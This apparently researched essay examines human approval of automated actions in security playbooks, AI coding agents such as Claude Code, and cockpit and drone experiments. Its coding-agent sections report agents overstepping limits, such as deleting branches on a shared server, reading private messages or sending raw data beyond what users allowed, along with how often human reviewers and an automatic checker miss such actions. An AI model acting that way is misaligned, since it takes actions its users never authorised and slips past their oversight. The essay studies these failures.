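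Elastic's sample chat message has a similar mistake. It prints the reviewer's optional notes after "Approved by", so the reviewer's name may not appear. The workflow's history may still include it.

The outcome is the easiest part of the record to get wrong. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording the human decision separately from the technical result, because a firewall error can stop an action that an administrator approved. LimaCharlie's script records the computer as isolated after giving the command, without separately checking that the connection is down. Elastic's workflow checks the result by counting errors from the last five minutes, but it runs the count immediately after the action, so errors from before the repair will still appear. Waiting five minutes before counting would fix this.

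### Undoing a block, and blocking the wrong machine

An administrator who isolates a computer by mistake can usually reconnect it with another click. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, an isolated computer stays connected to the Defender service. That connection can fail if the computer sends all its traffic through a VPN, and on some networks with web proxies the computer may not recover. If the computer is unresponsive, the administrator can download a script to reconnect it, which works only on that device and expires after three days.

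Isolating one machine can also affect others. If an analyst isolates a server that hosts virtual machines under Microsoft's Hyper-V, all of them lose their network connection. For essential servers, such as those that handle logins, Defender can automatically block some kinds of traffic and allow the rest, but an analyst who can only isolate a server or leave it alone doesn't have that option.

A late approval to block a network address can block the wrong machine. Many networks assign each device an address temporarily and may later give that address to another device. Suppose the software proposes at 2:00 to block the address of an infected laptop, and an analyst approves at 8:30. By then the laptop has a new address and an accountant's computer has the old one. The block cuts off the accountant's computer and leaves the infected laptop connected, even though the analyst judged the evidence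 in the message correctly.

Microsoft's software reduces this risk by attaching the block to the device. If a blocked device changes its address, other computers block the new address instead of the old one, although the change can take up to five minutes to reach them. When the administrator orders the block, the software checks whether another device is using the same address and, if so, shows a warning with a link to a search for the devices involved. LimaCharlie's isolation request also avoids the problem because it identifies the computer by its monitoring program.

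An approved action can also become outdated before it takes effect. When an analyst tries to isolate a computer that is switched off, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. An order given at 6 p.m. on Friday could take effect at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, on a laptop that a technician had cleaned over the weekend. To prevent this, the software would have to check the facts again when the laptop reconnects, or somebody would have to remember to cancel the order, because a check before approval could not detect the later change.

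### Intruder speed and approval delay

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, which is how long the intruder takes to move to another machine after getting into a network. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal break-ins in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Its competitor ReliaQuest (2026) reports an average of 34 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and a fastest time of four minutes. Both companies profit from customers' worry about speed, but their averages are close.

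Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations. Analysts can no longer assume that a minor-looking infection will stay minor for hours, but the 22-second figure is not the time they have to respond.

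Figures for the defenders' side come mostly from vendors, and they do not all time the same thing.

| Handling | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Up to 16 hours | Containment, according to ReliaQuest |
| Analysts with automated tools | About 8 minutes on average | Alert to report or closure, according to Huntress |
| Automatic | 4 minutes on average | Containment, according to ReliaQuest |
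| Automatic | 128 seconds | Detection to isolation in one case, according to Microsoft |

ReliaQuest describes its 16 hours as a maximum in one sentence of its announcement and as an average in another. The eight-minute figure in *Incident Response Automation*, from Huntress, which sells monitoring by human analysts, includes alerts that the analysts simply closed, so it isn't a containment time. None of these companies gives a separate figure for one-click approval.

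At QNET, a direct-selling company, two detectors flagged suspicious commands on a computer at 09:23:20. According to Microsoft, the software took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose to isolate the computer, 14 to start the playbook and 12 to isolate it. If an analyst had needed a minute to open an approval request and three minutes to decide, isolation would have taken roughly six minutes in total.

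On those numbers, the approval step would change the outcome only if the intruder spread between about two and six minutes after detection. With or without it, a slower intruder would be caught and one who needed only 27 seconds would escape. Nobody has published how many intruders spread within that window. The average breakout takes about half an hour, so an analyst who is at the desk and answers promptly should often be in time, though many attacks may be much faster than average.

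Breakout time is also measured from when the intruder gets in, which may be well before detection. In Microsoft's timeline for QNET, the user opened the malicious file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, so the intruder may have had up to 53 minutes before the first alert. Catching the file sooner could have saved far more time than cutting out an analyst's four minutes.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human review with automatic handling in a simulation of 73 attack cases over two days. In the automatic version, a language model immediately isolated a machine or user if it was at least 80 percent confident of an attack. It closed alerts it classified as harmless and sent the rest to a person.

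| Simulated result | Human reviews every alert | Language model acts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The model was faster but stopped barely half as many attacks, partly because it closed alerts about real attacks. The two medians may therefore come from different kinds of cases. The model also took 16 actions a day, two of them against innocent users or machines, such as an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95 percent only reduced this to 1.3 mistakes in 14 actions a day.

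A company could keep much of the speed by letting the model isolate machines but not close alerts. Analysts would then have to read the alerts the model now dismisses, which would use up much of the time it saves them.

### Experience with automatic responses

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tested automatic blocking on live government networks in four US states. The networks shared a feed of internet addresses, websites and files linked to attacks, and software blocked anything on the feed without waiting for a person's approval. The laboratory's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that the time to defend a network fell from about three days to less than three minutes. One state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day it was first observed.

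Charles Frick, who led the pilot, writes in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (2021) that in many organisations an analyst reviews each suspicious item by applying the same fixed rules, usually when other duties leave time. Most of the three days was therefore probably spent waiting, with very little judgement involved.

Under Frick's test, a block can be automatic if it would not disrupt the organisation even if the intelligence behind it were wrong. For example, blocking a website that nobody there has ever visited will almost certainly do no harm. In earlier pilot work, up to 99 percent of the items left after filtering out false positives passed this test. In the best case, a person would have to consider only 100 of 10,000 such items. At three minutes each, that would take five hours instead of 500. Frick also reports that checking the automatic blocks afterwards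 took less analyst time than approving each one would have.

These results are good evidence for automating blocks on things that nobody uses, but weak evidence about disconnecting a computer while someone is working on it. IACD's *Effects-Based Courses of Action* describes an experiment in which APL's cyber defence programme tried a broader response. An AI program distinguished data theft from ransomware, chose a response to each and had other software carry it out, while a human watched and could take over. The experiment covered two attack scenarios, and the account gives no error rates.

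Microsoft has more experience with this. Defender originally waited for approval before removing malware, but Microsoft made full automation the default for new customers in August 2020. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), a Microsoft blog post, says that in thousands of cases customers with full automation contained threats while others remained at high risk because approvals took so long. Customers with full automation also had 40 percent more malware removed. Microsoft's documentation still attributes this figure to "the past year", although it is almost six years old.

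If the two groups had faced equal amounts of malware, customers who kept some approvals would have removed about 71 percent as much as the others. But customers chose their own settings, or never changed them, and a company that leaves an old default in place may neglect its security in other ways. The figure also leaves out harmless files that the software removed by mistake, the error that approval is meant to prevent.

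### Which actions should wait for a human

APL set out a way of sorting responses in Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018).

| | A wrong action would do little harm | A wrong action could disrupt the business |
|---|---|---|
| Well-understood threat | Remove known malware automatically | Keep human oversight, for example if an essential website is compromised |
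| Unconfirmed threat | Block a suspect address that nobody has contacted; the best place to add automation | Investigate first; do not automate |

Few people dispute the extreme cases in this table. The harder case is isolating an ordinary office computer, which stops one person's work but can also stop an attack. In LimaCharlie's example, an analyst must approve the isolation. Splunk, another maker of security software, recommends a yes-or-no prompt, especially for new playbooks, in *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation*. The team can keep the prompt permanently or only until it trusts the playbook. Huntress would let software lock down a clearly compromised computer but leave ambiguous signals to a person.

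Microsoft automatically isolates such computers for a set time, but currently only if they are workstations. Microsoft says it requires at least 99 percent confidence for containment actions, measured on real customer data. By that standard, at most about one action in 100 would be wrong, compared with one in eight in the simulation.

The Australian and US guidance is more cautious. It warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal activity for an attack and disrupt services, and says SOAR platforms usually do not suit organisations without an experienced security team. Those organisations are also the least likely to have an analyst on duty overnight. Microsoft gives its small-business customers full automation and does not let them change it. The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider who maintains the automation. A small company may be right to rely on automation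 maintained by a vendor with data from many networks, even if it would be wrong to write its own playbooks. APL noticed that many organisations already let antivirus companies take actions that they would not allow their own automation to take.

Several researchers would base the need for human approval on whether an action can be reversed. *SENTINEL-RL* permits reversible containment once a second AI agent has checked it, but always holds irreversible network changes for a human. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) would authorize automatic defence only if its actions stay within set bounds and people can interrupt it, recover from it and reconstruct what happened. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that requiring approval for very fast decisions is theatre, which companies would soon remove anyway. It proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the machine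 may take.

A reversible action can still do permanent damage. Reconnecting a hospital server takes one click but does not restore the appointments that staff missed during the outage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore includes the question of whether the organisation can tolerate the time needed to reverse the action. Waiting can also do permanent damage, because nobody can retrieve data once an intruder has copied it.

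A simple calculation brings these considerations together. It is worth asking an analyst if

(1 − p) × d × W > p × s × L

Here p is the chance that the alert is real, d is the share of mistaken isolations that the analyst would refuse, and W is the loss from a mistaken isolation. The added chance that a real intruder spreads during the wait is s, and L is the loss if that happens. The formula leaves out the analyst's time and any correct isolations that the analyst refuses.

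Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert is 90 percent likely to be real, the analyst refuses 80 percent of mistaken actions, and waiting adds a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 loss when the alert is real. Waiting then costs $9,000 on average. If mistakenly isolating a laptop costs $500, asking the analyst saves only $40 on average, so the software should act at once. If mistakenly isolating a server costs $500,000, asking saves $40,000 and is worth the wait. But if the alert is 99 percent likely to be real, asking about the server saves only $4,000, while waiting costs $9,900. Two companies with identical servers could therefore reach opposite answers if one has better detection. If the analyst approves everything, asking prevents no mistakes and is never worthwhile.

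Elastic suggests removing the approval step gradually, one type of incident at a time, after reviewing enough cases. One measure it recommends is the share of proposals that reviewers accept. An analyst who approves everything without reading the requests would produce a perfect score, and the company might then automate an action that nobody had reviewed. Two of Elastic's other measures, how often the service improved and how often someone had to reverse the action, are safer because they measure the action's results, however carefully anyone read the request.

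## Permission prompts in an AI coding agent: what users let through

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31 percent of developers used such agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026. Most of the published data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

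Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model reads the code and writes a command to change it. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The programmer sees the command, now a staged action, and either releases it with a keypress or refuses it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes a third answer, "Yes, and don't ask again".

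The agent usually waits indefinitely for approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five programs that connect language models to tools and found that four set no time limit on an approval request. This is safe but leaves the agent idle. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses a study of Anthropic's workplace in which agents spent more time waiting for people than working. Since the model can write a command in seconds, most of the authorization latency is the wait for a human.

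### What users approve and what they switch off

Anthropic estimated that programmers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. Its engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97 percent.

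Meanwhile, many users were getting rid of the prompts. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

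These habits should have lowered the approval rate, since they remove easy approvals and the people quickest to approve from the data, but the rate rose. Users may have become less careful, or the model may have improved and proposed fewer bad commands, or both.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some cases involved both). One such prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script.

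### One dangerous prompt per session

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

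Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker, a second model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the checker disagreed, and subtraction gives the other cells of this table.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
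| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the checker caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. The numbers are small, but the same commands seem to be hard for both people and the checker to judge, which would make a human a weak backup.

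Testers also refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have answered so many requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

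The test for rubber-stamping compares how often reviewers approve good and bad proposals. Anthropic hasn't published how often these testers approved ordinary prompts, but the 97 percent approval rate from real use is a rough substitute. Combined with the testers' 86 percent approval rate for dangerous commands, it gives a d′ of about 0.8, versus 1.8 for approver B in the earlier example. After 50 prompts, the testers approved 95 percent of dangerous commands, which lowers d′ to about 0.2, close to pure rubber-stamping.

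If such reviewers answered 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, they would probably stop one or two of the ten, with nearly a one-in-four chance of stopping none. They would also refuse about 300 harmless commands.

### How well the study reflects real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its checker, which is a reason to look closely at how the company set up the comparison.

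The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment, so they had little to lose. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. Some approvals may even have been reasonable, since deleting everything in a test folder harms nobody. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows that the same command can be safe in one workspace and destructive in another, so a reviewer who sees only its text cannot tell whether it is safe. However, people who know they are being evaluated may be more alert than usual.

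The swap probably also made the checker's job easier. The checker mainly compares actions with the user's request, and the new command didn't have to be related to what the tester had asked for. Real mistakes tend to be closer to the request. When Anthropic tested the checker in March on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the checker missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9 to 30 percent.

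Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions that used the checker. A model graded both the harm and how explicit the request had been.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also depend on which sessions the software flags. In a made-up example, each mode produces 63 harmful sessions, but the software flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 checked ones, perhaps because it also flags attempts that the checker blocked. The rates would then be 6.3 percent for manual sessions and 2.4 percent for checked ones, even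 though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

Even so, the ordinary prompt is not a reliable safeguard. If real programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly six in ten.

### What independent researchers found

Two experiments from 2026, neither by Anthropic, measured how often the same people approved good and bad requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

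In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests | Bad ones approved | Good ones approved | Time per decision |
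|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | 86% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest evidence | 6 of 12 | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds (median) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% | 94% | 8 seconds (mean) |

People in these experiments did better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because they saw bad requests so often, and rare things are easy to miss. Yan's figure also includes actions that many users would welcome. Almost nine in ten people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the approval rate to 32 percent.

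In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest evidence shown to participants restated the user's instruction, listed the relevant earlier steps and explained what the action would do in combination with them. It cut approvals of bad requests by more than half, while approvals of good ones fell by only six points. Participants became better at telling good requests from bad, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. A plain list of every earlier step worked nearly as well, with 32.5 percent of bad requests approved, and the study was too small to show that the fullest version's layout helped.

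The extra evidence roughly doubled the time per decision, from 16 seconds to 33. For 10,000 prompts, review time rises from 45 hours to 92. Few teams would accept the longer review for every command, particularly when most are harmless.

Yan's experiment also provides a small test of whether people are more careful when they see fewer permission prompts. For some participants, a model let eight harmless actions through without a prompt, so they reviewed only the other ten. These participants were not visibly more careful. They approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 percent among those who had to answer all 18 prompts. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how a programmer would treat the hundredth prompt of the day.

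*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

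In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of 203 developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. Checking the finished code may not be enough, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in it.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Seventy percent of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved without close review, against 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve faster. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behavior, so they are better evidence that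 careless approval is common than of how common it is.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. So the same users who approve almost every command often reject plans.

A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user usually sees it before the agent changes anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that approvers get the most information from plans and previews of file changes, and the least from a raw one-line command, which is the most common kind of prompt.

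Most of the rejections probably have little to do with safety, although Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65 percent said that the agent had misunderstood the task and 54 percent that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Programmers have strong opinions about how to build things, so they can disagree with a plan even when it is safe.

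Even so, rejecting a plan for reasons other than safety can prevent harm. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (versions of the code), and it tried to delete copies on a shared server. A plan that mentioned the server would have let the user object that this was more than they had asked for, even if they weren't thinking about safety.

A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that people judge plans independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work on a dataset with a coding agent. At each of four decisions about method, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Following it wasn't a mistake, since either option was defensible, but the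 analysts mostly chose the option it favoured even though they were paying attention to the question.

Plan approval cannot entirely replace step approval, because the agent has not yet written the commands when the user approves the plan. A user who approves a plan to update the customer table cannot see whether the command will change the test copy or the real one. The plan may also become outdated as the agent learns more about the code. It makes sense to use plans to settle what the agent should do and keep separate approval for the few steps that could cause lasting damage.

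### Handing routine approvals to a checker

Anthropic responded by asking people for approval less often. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. In this mode, the checker takes over most approvals. This moves routine actions from staging to pre-authorization, with a machine determining which actions count as routine.

In the March version, Claude could read information and edit files inside the project folder without review, since a programmer can usually reverse such edits. Everything else went to the checker, which received the user's messages and the proposed actions. It did not receive Claude's explanations, because Anthropic did not want Claude to talk it into a bad decision. A quick filter screened each action first, and only those it flagged received a slower review.

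| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review removed nearly all the false alarms but let through about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught. A person reviewing the flagged actions might have let through more, judging by the testers, who approved 86 percent of dangerous commands.

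When the checker blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Some actions need human approval in every mode, including any the user has listed in an "ask" rule. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, so it can be stricter than the manual setup it replaces.

The time savings look large. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), but those users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive.

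### When a human should still approve

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and warned against replacing careful human review with it on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

Some customers limit automatic approval. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. At Garner Health, a manager has configured the checker not to approve messages to other people. Both kinds of action are hard to undo, and the person in charge will have to answer for them.

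The independent developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't keep anyone safe but objects that the checker still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. In the example of 10,000 prompts, a checker that stops 89 percent would catch about nine of the ten dangerous commands but would still have roughly a 69 percent chance of missing at least one. Willison (2026) wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable. That would limit the damage no matter who approves the command, but an agent that has to repair a live database needs access to it.

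A checker can also lack information that the user has. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the checker correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. The best argument for asking a human in doubtful cases is that the user knows what the request meant.

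But reviewing production changes by hand only works if the reviews are better than those in Anthropic's study. Making prompts rare is unlikely to be enough, since testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. The approver also needs to see what the command would do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to let through destructive commands and changes to production settings.

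*Shall We Approve?* describes a more direct method. Before anyone approves a command, software runs it on a copy of the workspace and records what happens. In that system a language model makes the decision, but a person could use the same record. A programmer who sees that a command would delete 40,000 customer records is much more likely to refuse it than one who sees only the command.

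## Experiments on people who approve a machine's proposals

Researchers studied this kind of approval in aircraft cockpits long before coding agents existed. They call it management by consent, and they call a veto window management by exception.

### Pilots who approved more than they expected

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

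The conflicts were of the two kinds that Olson and Sarter (1999) had distinguished in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as with an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the machine go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example. On some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. After entering a new runway, a pilot checks that it appears on the display and moves on, and so may miss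 the deletion.

Olson argues that pilots in automated cockpits now check only the readings they expect to change instead of scanning all their instruments. These checks can confirm that the machine did what the pilots wanted, but not that it did nothing else. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the relevant information still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar numbers.

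Too much trust in machines does not fully explain these results. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, but also when they had low trust in the automation. A pilot who distrusts the automation may still not know what to look for.

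### Approval and veto with simulated drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared three ways for one person to control several simulated drones in a search for targets. Approving the software's proposals worked clearly better than controlling the drones by hand or letting the software act unless the person vetoed it.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, got a better result for the veto. They trained 12 people to run four simulated armed drones and gave each person one of four versions of the software. In three versions, the operator had to order every drone to arm and fire. One of these showed the schedule as a table, another as a coloured timeline, and the third added the computer's suggestions for relieving busy periods. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator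 used a veto box, which appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

Each person flew two half-hour missions, one with more changes of plan than the other. In the busier mission, the veto group scored highest and the group with suggestions scored lowest, and only the difference between those two was statistically significant. The suggestions seem to have hurt performance by leading operators to try to perfect the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next few minutes. None of the four versions offered a complete strike for approval, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict Ruff and colleagues.

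The missions also tested whether operators would keep the drones from attacking a target that commanders had withdrawn. A message with an audible alert told them of each withdrawal. Operators failed once in the quieter mission, which nominally had two such targets per person, and seven times in the busier one, which nominally had three. Those are failure rates of one in 24 and about one in five.

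Wrong strikes were more common with the veto and with the plain table than with the other two versions, but eight strikes are too few to establish a difference. Before firing, the veto software checked conditions such as the drone's position and the time, which could still be met after a target had been withdrawn. The score already included a penalty for wrong strikes, so the veto group's lead depends partly on the size of that penalty.

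Most of the delay occurred because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them. This accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the quieter mission and 72 percent in the busier one. Software that prepares an action sooner saves little time if the approver notices it late.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up a correct judgement. Participants in an imaginary drone mission saw eight greyscale pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had shown.

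After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
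| Correct before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed course on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. Its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a human-like robot and in 65.1 percent with a machine that showed its answer in a text box. Their initial confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

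The design made it fairly reasonable to defer to the robot, because participants could not check the symbol again after it disappeared, and online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people defer to a machine whose quality they can't judge, but it does not show that they would ignore evidence in front of them. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures.

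Participants were also less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The stakes therefore had some effect, but not enough to keep bad advice from swaying them.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In the largest of these experiments, people could often check the advice themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its partly obscured wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

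People changed their first answer 23 percent of the time. This rate is not directly comparable to the much higher rates in the robot experiments, because a random suggestion on a two-way choice agrees with the first answer half the time. If people changed their answers only after a disagreement, they gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements.

In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to doubt themselves. When they later received AI advice, those who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers, while those with perfect practice scores changed 18 percent.

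Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more reliant on it. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most.

### Military cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, civilians followed wrong AI advice about 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent.

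The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly during practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers credit military education and familiarity with AI, though they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar to everyone. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians treated the two almost alike.

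Kahn and colleagues also probably far overstate how often participants rejected correct AI advice. They report a rate of about 45 percent in both groups, which would make distrust a much more common mistake than automation bias. They describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 percent of them with AI advice, would have had about 519 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer, and to count cadets who kept that answer as rejecting advice.

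In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US cadets who did command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant for three months, which gave them time to get to know their adviser. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the share was nearly the same for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the assistant next recommended protecting civilians even if more people died overall, 28 of those 30 changed again.

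No choice in this dilemma was simply wrong, so the study measures influence rather than error. It had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets who changed their minds might have done so anyway. Still, the cadets had just stated their own view on a grave question, and many gave it up after a short written recommendation. Experienced officers might respond differently from cadets, who are still in training. None of these experiments tested security analysts.

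### Why checking fades

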